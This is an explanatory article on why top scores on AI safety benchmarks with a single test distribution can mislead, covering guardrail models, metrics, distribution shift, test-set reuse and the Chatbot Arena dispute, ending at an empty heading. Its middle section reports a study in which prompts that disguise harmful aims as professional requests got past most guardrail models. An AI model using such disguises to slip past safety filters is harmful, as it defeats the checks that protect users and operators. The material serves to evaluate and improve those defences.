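# Illusory Progress on AI Safety Benchmarks That Use a Single Test Distribution

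## How safety methods are scored on benchmarks

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of an ability relevant to safety, such as spotting malicious requests, telling true answers from false ones, or resisting attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. Researchers run competing methods on the same items, compare the scores, and tend to treat a new top score as progress. In many of these benchmarks, the training and test items come from the same source. A method can lead on such a benchmark but not on data from elsewhere, in which case the progress is illusory for anyone who wants to use the method outside the benchmark.

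### Benchmarks and the random split

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and test parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks methods by their scores. This arrangement dates to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, developers may use the training items however they like, and the test items are used to rank the results.

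Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released in December 2023 to label chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe, is a typical case. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took opening prompts from a dataset collected by Anthropic and used one of Meta's own models to write the replies. Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks the company's models to find their faults, labelled the prompts and replies using six categories of harm. The researchers then randomly assigned three quarters of the 13,997 prompts with replies to training and the remaining quarter, about 3,500, to testing.

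After a split like that, the test items resemble the training items in nearly every respect. The prompts come from the same crowd of people, the replies from the same model and the labels from the same red team working to the same rules. Those sources and rules fix the *test distribution*, the population of cases that the test set samples. Call it D. If h is the method and each item is a prompt x with a correct label y, the error that a researcher would like to know is

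R(D) = the average, over pairs (x, y) drawn from D, of loss(h(x), y)

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody can compute this average over the whole population, so the researcher computes it over the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which the second number estimates the first: the test items had no part in building the method, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The law of large numbers does the rest. A method that gets 90% of 3,500 test items right has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point.

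That is a strong guarantee, but it covers only new items drawn from D. Ten times as many test items from the same source would shrink the margin to about a third of a point, but the score would still estimate the same quantity. The extra items would add no information about prompts that other people write or that other labellers judge by different rules.

### The things that get scored

**Guardrail models**, such as Llama Guard, read a user's prompt, a chatbot's reply or both, and label them safe or unsafe so that the surrounding software can block unsafe content. Qwen3Guard, which was trained on more than 1.19 million samples, adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Newer guardrail models also explain their verdicts. For example, YuFeng-XGuard, another Alibaba model, gives a risk category and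 a written explanation with each verdict (*TRACE*, 2026). **Prompt detectors** check only the input, often for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse.

**Toxicity classifiers** are older and were first developed for comment sections. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short piece of text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The service stays active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

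**Truthfulness tests** score the language model itself by the share of its answers that are true. The questions often invite a popular misconception. In multiple-choice versions, the model only has to choose a true option over the false ones. A **hallucination detector** is a separate tool that estimates whether another model made up its answer.

**Lie-detecting probes** use a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score for a property such as dishonesty. Researchers fit the weights on examples they have already sorted into honest and dishonest, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

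**Jailbreak defences** can be almost anything that makes jailbreaks fail, such as extra training, a filter in front of the model, or a second model that checks the output. Researchers score a defence by trying to jailbreak the model it protects.

**Reward models** give each reply a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to train other models and to pick the highest-scoring of several generated replies, a procedure called best-of-N that *RM-Bench* (2024) tests on code and mathematics. The usual test of a reward model is a forced choice. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and the reward model is correct if it scores the preferred reply higher, so random guessing would average 50%.

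### The metrics

*Accuracy* is the share of items a method gets right. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Both depend on a threshold, since most detectors produce a score and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the software acts on it. Suppose a detector gives these scores to two harmful and two harmless prompts:

| Prompt | Correct label | Score |
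|---|---|---|
| How do I get into my neighbour's house while they're away? | harmful | 0.9 |
| Write an email that looks as if my colleague's bank sent it. | harmful | 0.4 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | 0.6 |
| What can I cook for six people? | harmless | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the burglary prompt and the Python question, so its accuracy is 50% and its false positive rate is 50%. At 0.7, it flags only the burglary prompt. Accuracy rises to 75% and the false positive rate drops to 0%, but the detector misses the fake bank email prompt. At 0.3, it catches both harmful prompts but still flags the Python question, so accuracy is again 75%.

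*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The burglary request (0.9) scores above both the Python question (0.6) and the cooking question (0.1). The bank email (0.4) scores above the cooking question but below the Python question. The harmful item therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and perfect ordering gets 1.0.

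Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can rank detectors differently from how they rank at the single threshold a user chooses. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports results for the detectors MDJudge and CIDER on the training split of WildGuardMix, a large moderation dataset. MDJudge has the better AUROC, 0.80 against 0.74, but a worse FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, at 0.76 against 0.66.

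Papers on guardrails also use *precision*, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and *recall*, the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Many researchers test for overblocking with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026).

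The main score for jailbreak defences is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets past the defence. A lower rate is better for the defender. The rate depends on who judges success and on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate depends even more on the attack, since an attacker who tunes the attack to the defence may do far better than one who reuses old prompts.

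### From the test distribution to deployment

All of these metrics are averages over D, or over pairs of items from D in the case of AUROC. A bank that puts a guardrail in front of its chatbot needs the average over a different population, the prompts its own customers will send and the bank's own view of which ones are harmful. Call that deployment distribution D′:

R(D′) = the average, over pairs (x, y) drawn from D′, of loss(h(x), y)

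D and D′ can differ in the mix of harmful and harmless items, in the labelling rules, or in the prompts themselves.

A change in the proportion of harmful prompts can greatly change precision, even if the model stays the same. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card gives a later version of Llama Guard a precision of 95% on English test prompts, with 94% recall and a false positive rate of 5.7%. These figures imply that a little over half of the test prompts were harmful. If only 100 of every 10,000 prompts from customers were harmful, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the guardrail would catch 94 of the 100 but also flag about 564 harmless prompts. Precision would fall to 14%, although the model would be no worse at classifying either kind of prompt.

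Safety benchmarks differ in what they label "unsafe". *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing datasets for covering fragments of the risk and sorting them into inconsistent categories. The Qwen Team's results for Qwen3Guard also show inconsistent labelling. The model can treat "controversial" cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and neither mode suits both ToxicChat, a dataset of real user queries, and Aegis, another prompt dataset, because they label borderline cases differently. The largest version's F1 on ToxicChat is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis it is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

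Inan and colleagues also tested Llama Guard outside its own dataset. On its own test prompts it had an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. On ToxicChat its lead was smaller, at 0.626 against 0.588, and on a dataset built by OpenAI it fell slightly behind, at 0.847 against 0.856. Llama Guard's drop in score is hard to interpret because AUPRC depends on the share of unsafe items in a dataset. Comparing the two systems on the same items is more informative, though each did best, relative to the other, on data labelled to its own maker's policy. Meta acknowledges in its model card that this is to be expected.

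When the prompts themselves change, a method's average error on the test distribution, R(D), places no limit on its average error on the new one, R(D′). For example, a filter that flags any prompt containing the word "bomb" scores R(D) = 0 if every harmful prompt in D contains the word and no harmless prompt does. If D′ consists of requests for poison recipes and innocent questions about bath bombs, the filter gets every prompt wrong, and R(D′) = 1. Other choices of D′ could give any error from 0 to 1, and R(D) would still be 0. The same problem applies to more sophisticated methods, because R(D) reflects only what a method does with items that D can produce. Trained detectors can rely on subtler shortcuts than a keyword. Rankings can also reverse, since a rival that errs on 10% of prompts under both distributions trails the keyword filter by 10 points on D and beats it by 90 on D′.

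Using the error on D to bound the error on D′ requires an assumption about how the two are related. Suppose at least 80% of deployment prompts are effectively draws from D, labelled by the same rules, and the rest could be anything. In the worst case the method fails on all of the rest, so R(D′) ≤ 0.8 × R(D) + 0.2. A 5% error on the benchmark then guarantees an error of at most 24% in deployment. This bound depends mostly on the 80% figure, which no test on D can establish.

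Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, set out a general version that other researchers proved in 2007:

R(D′) ≤ R(D) + d(D, D′) + label gap

The term d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one set of prompts. It runs from 0, when the prompts have the same distribution, to 2, when they never overlap. The label gap measures how far the two labelling rules disagree about the same prompts. An error rate can never exceed 1, so when d is 2 the inequality holds but gives no information about the error rate. No finite sample is enough to estimate d for arbitrary distributions. Later theorems use distances that researchers can estimate from samples, but most of the theorems Redko and colleagues survey still contain some term that researchers cannot estimate.

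Better training methods do not remove the need for assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that have labelled examples from D but only unlabelled ones from D′. They proved that a shared labelling rule does not guarantee success, even when combined with only one of two further assumptions, either that the two sets of prompts are similar or that some classifier available to the learner does well on both. These results apply to every learning algorithm that has no labelled examples from D′, and a random split of D contains no such examples, however large it is.

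## When a top score counts as progress

A claim of progress compares two methods. Suppose method B has a higher accuracy than an older method A on the test distribution D, and let m be its margin:

m(D) = accuracy of B on D − accuracy of A on D

B's gain is *illusory* if m(D) is positive but the margin is zero or negative on the other distributions that the claim is meant to cover. Results on other distributions therefore matter if a developer calls B a better guardrail, but not if the developer says only that B is better at labelling prompts from D.

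A drop in B's score on new data does not make its gain illusory. Compare two possible outcomes when researchers move both methods from D to a new distribution D′:

| Outcome | A on D | B on D | A on D′ | B on D′ | B's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain survives | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% | +10, then +10 |
| The gain was illusory | 80% | 90% | 70% | 65% | +10, then −5 |

If both methods lose 20 points, anyone who expected 90% accuracy will be disappointed, but switching from A to B is still worth 10 points. If A loses 10 points and B loses 25, users would have done better to keep A. In general,

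m(D′) = m(D) − (B's fall − A's fall)

so the gain disappears when B falls further than A by at least the original margin. A study that reports only how far B fell cannot settle the matter.

This worry predates language models. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that simple classifiers usually do almost as well as sophisticated ones. Uncertainties that the usual comparisons ignore can outweigh the small difference between them, so the apparent superiority of the newer methods "may be something of an illusion".

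### Six premises

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such inferences as M ∧ A → I: a measurement M supports a conclusion I only together with some assumptions A. Here M is B's top score on D, and I is the conclusion that B is an advance for the people who will use it. The assumptions can be set out as six premises:

1. The score is a fair estimate of performance on D. This fails if B's training data contained the test items, which researchers call contamination, or if developers tried many versions on the same test set and kept the luckiest.
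2. The score reflects the target property and not marks of the dataset. If every harmful prompt came from one website and every harmless one from another, a detector could score well by telling the websites apart.
3. The labels measure the property that the benchmark is named after. Labels that record only whether a comment contains swear words do not measure toxicity.
4. Cases elsewhere are of the same kind. A lie detector built from false statements about geography may not recognise a dishonest sales pitch.
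5. The inputs do not react to the method. People whose prompts a filter blocks may reword them until they get through.
6. Using the method does not change the inputs it sees. When a developer trains a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, the chatbot starts to produce replies unlike those on which the reward model was tested, even though nobody is trying to fool it.

If all six premises hold, B's lead should carry over. If one fails, the lead may still carry over, because the failure may hurt A just as much. For example, wrong labels on 5% of the test items lower the scores of two good detectors by similar amounts. A false premise removes the reason for trusting the gain, but showing that the gain was illusory takes a comparison on other data.

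### Image classifiers kept their ranking

The strongest evidence in favour of trusting top scores comes from image classification. By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. Many suspected that the winners had merely adapted to the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew 2,000 new pictures from the collection behind CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Flickr, the main source for ImageNet, and followed the original labelling instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of classifiers on both the old and the new images. These are some of their results:

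| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
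| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every classifier lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, yet the order barely changed. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%
ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are greater than 1, so leads grew on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in the table beat random features by 12.8 points on the old images and by 22.4 on the new ones. If the later classifiers had scored well because they were adapted to the old test images, their leads should have shrunk.

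Much of the drop in accuracy came from the new images themselves. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed only in how reliably paid workers had to recognise the object in a photograph for it to be included. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test in the version meant to match ImageNet, 3.2 points lower in a second version, and 2.1 points higher in the version with the most recognisable photographs. That range of about 14 points is roughly as large as the accuracy gap between the best and worst neural networks newer than AlexNet.

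In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why the supposedly matched version was so hard. About ten workers had judged each photograph, which gives only a noisy estimate of how recognisable it is. Candidates from Flickr were probably harder overall than the photographs already in ImageNet, so more of those with high estimates had been overestimated by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers, the workers recognised the original ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy unexplained.

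Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which harder images lower every score and leave the ranking alone. Each classifier has a single skill level s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose all images are equally difficult, so that σ = 0. At difficulty μ = 0, classifiers with skills 1 and 2 score 84% and 98%. At μ = 1 they score 50% and 84%. Whatever the values of μ and σ, the more skilled classifier stays ahead. Its lead can reverse only if something besides this one skill affects the scores, such as how heavily each classifier relies on a shortcut that works on one distribution and misleads on the other.

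### Accuracy on the line, and off it

Later studies found the same regularity well beyond rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data included satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. After a standard rescaling of the accuracies, a straight line explained at least 94% of the variation in nine of the ten main comparisons they list. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they retrained the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on this dataset, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

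The ImageNot result, though, is about model designs that were each trained from scratch on the new data. Someone who downloads a guardrail gets an already trained model, along with any shortcuts it learned from the old data.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test breast cancer detection, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The relationship was also weak in one version of the wildlife data and on CIFAR-10 pictures with one kind of random noise added. Their mathematical account of the line assumes that the shift does not depend on the models being tested. If an adversary who knows the models picks the shift, the pattern may not hold.

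In these exceptions, familiar accuracy predicts little. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which higher familiar accuracy goes with lower accuracy on new data. The researchers took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers at once with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals often had lower accuracy at the new one. This pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They saw inverse patterns to some extent in four of five further datasets.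 On such data, a developer who keeps the version with the best in-distribution score can discard the one that performs best elsewhere.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows one way to produce this reversal, using images of coloured digits. In the training data, a digit's colour partly predicted its label, and some labels were wrong. Colour was less predictive in the new test. When models trained long enough to fit even the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution did worse on the new test. The usual positive relationship returned if the labels were clean or training stopped early.

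An average can also hide a large group of test items on which models with better in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such groups. One test set was CivilComments, where models must spot toxic comments and the unfamiliar data differ in which identities, such as religions or races, the comments mention. Using 710 language models, the researchers found a group of about 25,000 comments, roughly half of the unfamiliar ones, that showed this reversal. To guard against a fluke, they chose the comments using some of the models and checked the result on others. In random groups of the same size, models with better in-distribution accuracy still tended to do better. Groups of the hardest items showed almost no relationship, so difficulty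 does not explain the reversal.

*Accuracy on the Line* describes a regularity in particular datasets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of these datasets lack the changes that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses shortcuts, which would explain why the line held so often. If so, the image results are good evidence that rankings hold when new cases are harder versions of the old ones. They are much weaker evidence that rankings hold when a shortcut stops working or when people choose inputs with the detector in mind, both of which are common problems for safety methods.

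Language models are also harder to compare because their developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, whereas all the classifiers in a traditional ImageNet comparison learned from the same training images. As the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out, a worse model may rank higher because it saw more material resembling the test.

### Ten guardrail models on new prompts

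In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (November 2025) tested ten guardrail models on prompts from public datasets and on 145 prompts written for the study. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful aim in a professional setting. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Young reports accuracy separately on public and new prompts for nine of the ten models. The last column below gives each model's accuracy on all harmless prompts, public and new combined.

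| Model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
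| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Unlike the image classifiers, the guardrails changed order. Qwen3Guard-8B dropped from first place to fifth, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.1, where 1 would mean identical orders. Qwen3Guard-8B lost 57.2 points while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost 6.5, so Qwen3Guard-8B's lead of 34.8 points became a deficit of 15.9. Young puts the margin of error on the new prompts at 8.2 points, which is too wide to separate the top three but too small to explain this reversal. If accuracy is the right measure and the claim covers prompts like these, Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B meets the definition of an illusory gain.

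However, accuracy is a poor measure here because the two sets have very different shares of harmful prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful. The make-up of the public set is less clear because the rows of Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, while the stated total is 1,445. Both that total and the published accuracies fit if 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, were left out of the analysis. That would leave 800 harmful and 500 harmless public prompts.

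With those numbers, a baseline that flags every prompt would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, where it would far outscore every guardrail. A model can therefore do better on the new prompts just by flagging more. The three models that score highest on the new prompts are also the three least accurate on harmless prompts, and two of them get more than a third of those wrong. Ten harmless examples are too few to show whether any model can tell a disguised attack from a real business question.

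The change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains much more of the fall for some models than for others. Across all the prompts, LlamaGuard-3-8B gets 97.3% of the harmless ones right but only 21.8% of the harmful ones. If those rates were the same in both sets, its accuracy would still drop from 51% to 27%, which is nearly all of the 26-point fall that Young reports. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B explains only about 3 points of its 57-point fall. That model got much worse at spotting harmful prompts, catching about 90% of those in the public set and at most 36% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half in each set.

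Young suggests that contamination may be responsible for the collapse, and Qwen3Guard-8B's results are consistent with that. But the new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age. Young wrote them to be subtle, in styles expected to get past guardrails, so even a model that had never seen a public test prompt could score lower on them. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many chatbot operators would want answered. Young's annotators usually agreed on whether a prompt was harmful, but a guardrail built to a different policy could still let a prompt like this one through.

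The results on public jailbreaks are also evidence against contamination as a general explanation. The average error rate across all the models was 57% on a public collection of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 and 55% on another, although developers had had plenty of time to train on both. On the blunter requests in JailbreakBench, error rates were between 9% and 28%, depending on the category. Wording seems to matter a great deal even among prompts that have long been public.

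Young acknowledges that the gap could come from distribution shift, overfitting to certain styles of prompt or real differences in ability. Recht and colleagues tried to change only the images and build the test set the same way, whereas Young changed the prompts, their style and the share of harmful ones at once. A test closer to that of Recht and colleagues would use new prompts as blunt as those in JailbreakBench, with the same mix of harmful and harmless. If Qwen3Guard-8B still caught about 90% of the harmful ones, memorised test items would be unlikely to explain its high public score.

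## Choosing winners repeatedly on the same test set

Premise 1, that the score is a fair estimate of performance on D, can fail when researchers pick the best of many versions on the same test set, even if no method has trained on any test item.

Suppose a test has 500 items and a method's true accuracy on D is 80%. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured accuracy and the true one, is

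√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

A single measurement is about as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80% and each making errors independently of the others. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would score about 84%. If retested on 500 new items, its expected score would be 80%.

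This inflation grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as the test gets larger:

| Equally good versions tried | Inflation with 500 items | Inflation with 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |

If method B is the best of 50 versions and baseline A ran once with its default settings, selection inflates B's margin over A by the full 4 points. If A is also the best of 50 versions, the two inflations cancel on average.

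Versions of a method rarely make independent errors. Two versions of a detector tend to fail on the same hard prompts, so if a test contains many of those, both scores drop together. Only the noise that differs between versions can produce a lucky winner. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If every version is 80% accurate and errors are independent, a version fails on 20% of the prompts that another version gets wrong. If it fails on 80% of them instead, ρ is 0.75 and the inflation from 50 versions halves to 2 points.

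*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that ImageNet models agree with each other more than their accuracy alone implies, and proves that such similarity limits overfitting to the test set. This helps explain why image classifiers kept their ranking on the new test sets of Recht and colleagues. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred prediction competitions on the website Kaggle. Teams could check their scores repeatedly against one test set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the rankings on the two sets gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

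### Limiting what the scores reveal

A developer who uses past scores to build the next version can inflate a score much more than one who only picks the best of many versions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions with yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. On average, the kept sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a 500-item test, the best of 500 sets of random guesses would score about 57%, but the majority vote would score about 71%. On new items, both would be right half the time. Honest developers do a milder version of this when they keep every change that raises the score and drop every change that lowers it.

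Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, shows participants fewer scores:

1. The organiser computes the new submission's accuracy on the test set.
2. If it beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, the organiser shows the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, the organiser shows the previous best again.

With a step of one point, a participant might see the following:

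| Submission | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 81% |
| 4 | 81.1% | 81% |
| 5 | 82.4% | 82% |

The participant never learns that submission 2 was slightly better than submission 1. With this step, the number shown can change only about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes, which limits how much anyone can learn about the labels from the scores. For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Showing every score, as Kaggle did, allows errors on the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the potential error by ten under Kaggle's system, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the exponent from 1/3 to 0.4 by adding randomness.

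These bounds are too loose to help with small tests. For 50 submissions and 500 items, the Ladder's formula gives a bound of about 20 points, even before multiplying by its constant factor. The formula also assumes that test items are independent draws from one distribution and, in its simplest form, that nobody has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

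Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The top ten barely changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. Only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the first-place submission, so the test could not separate most of the leaders.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, protect test data in a different way. Their *reusable holdout* lets a developer use the training set freely but puts a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the held-out data:

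1. The developer submits a method, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
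4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that the developer cannot work out exactly where it lies.

Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples with random features and random labels, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst chose features that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set when it was reused in the ordinary way. With Thresholdout, this overfitting essentially disappeared. Thresholdout's guarantee holds for an enormous number of questions to the held-out set as long as few of the methods tested overfit, but it also requires the examples to be drawn independently from one distribution.

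Neither mechanism can protect a benchmark whose labels are public, since developers can compute every score themselves. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay introducing his 2025 book on benchmarks, Hardt points out that statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Even with hidden labels, both mechanisms protect only the estimate of accuracy on D, so a detector that succeeds by telling two websites apart would pass either one.

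### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about picking winners concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by general quality, not safety. Visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main site before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the separate vision leaderboard. The conference version adds that one provider tested 27 variants before publishing one, which took second place.

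Some of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they tested the effect directly with its models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they describe its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

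LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of variance, and that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. LMArena estimates that private testing inflates a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the inflation fades as new votes come in. It also says that any provider may test privately, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

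The operators are right that the identical copies differed by no more than chance would often produce, but a provider can exploit chance differences by publishing only the higher score. The copies' margins of error, about 20 points either way, imply a standard error of about 10 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then initially score about 20 points too high, which is closer to Arena's estimate than to a gain of 100 points. Fresh votes shrink this inflation, halving it if as many arrive after the selection as before it. A fixed safety benchmark gets no fresh items, so the inflation stays.

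*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena's position, adds that the simulation mixes lucky variants with variants that are truly better, and that benchmarks are partly meant to find the better ones. That is fair, although "better" here means more likely to win votes from Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate against a fixed rival model rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

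Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge rather than human voters. MMLU is also a weak check on whether the model became better at conversation elsewhere. Still, the ArenaHard gain is far too large to be luck, and it would probably hold on new prompts from the site. Whether it carries over to other users depends on premise 4, that cases elsewhere are of the same kind, and more votes on Arena cannot test that premise.

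### Test prompts in the training data

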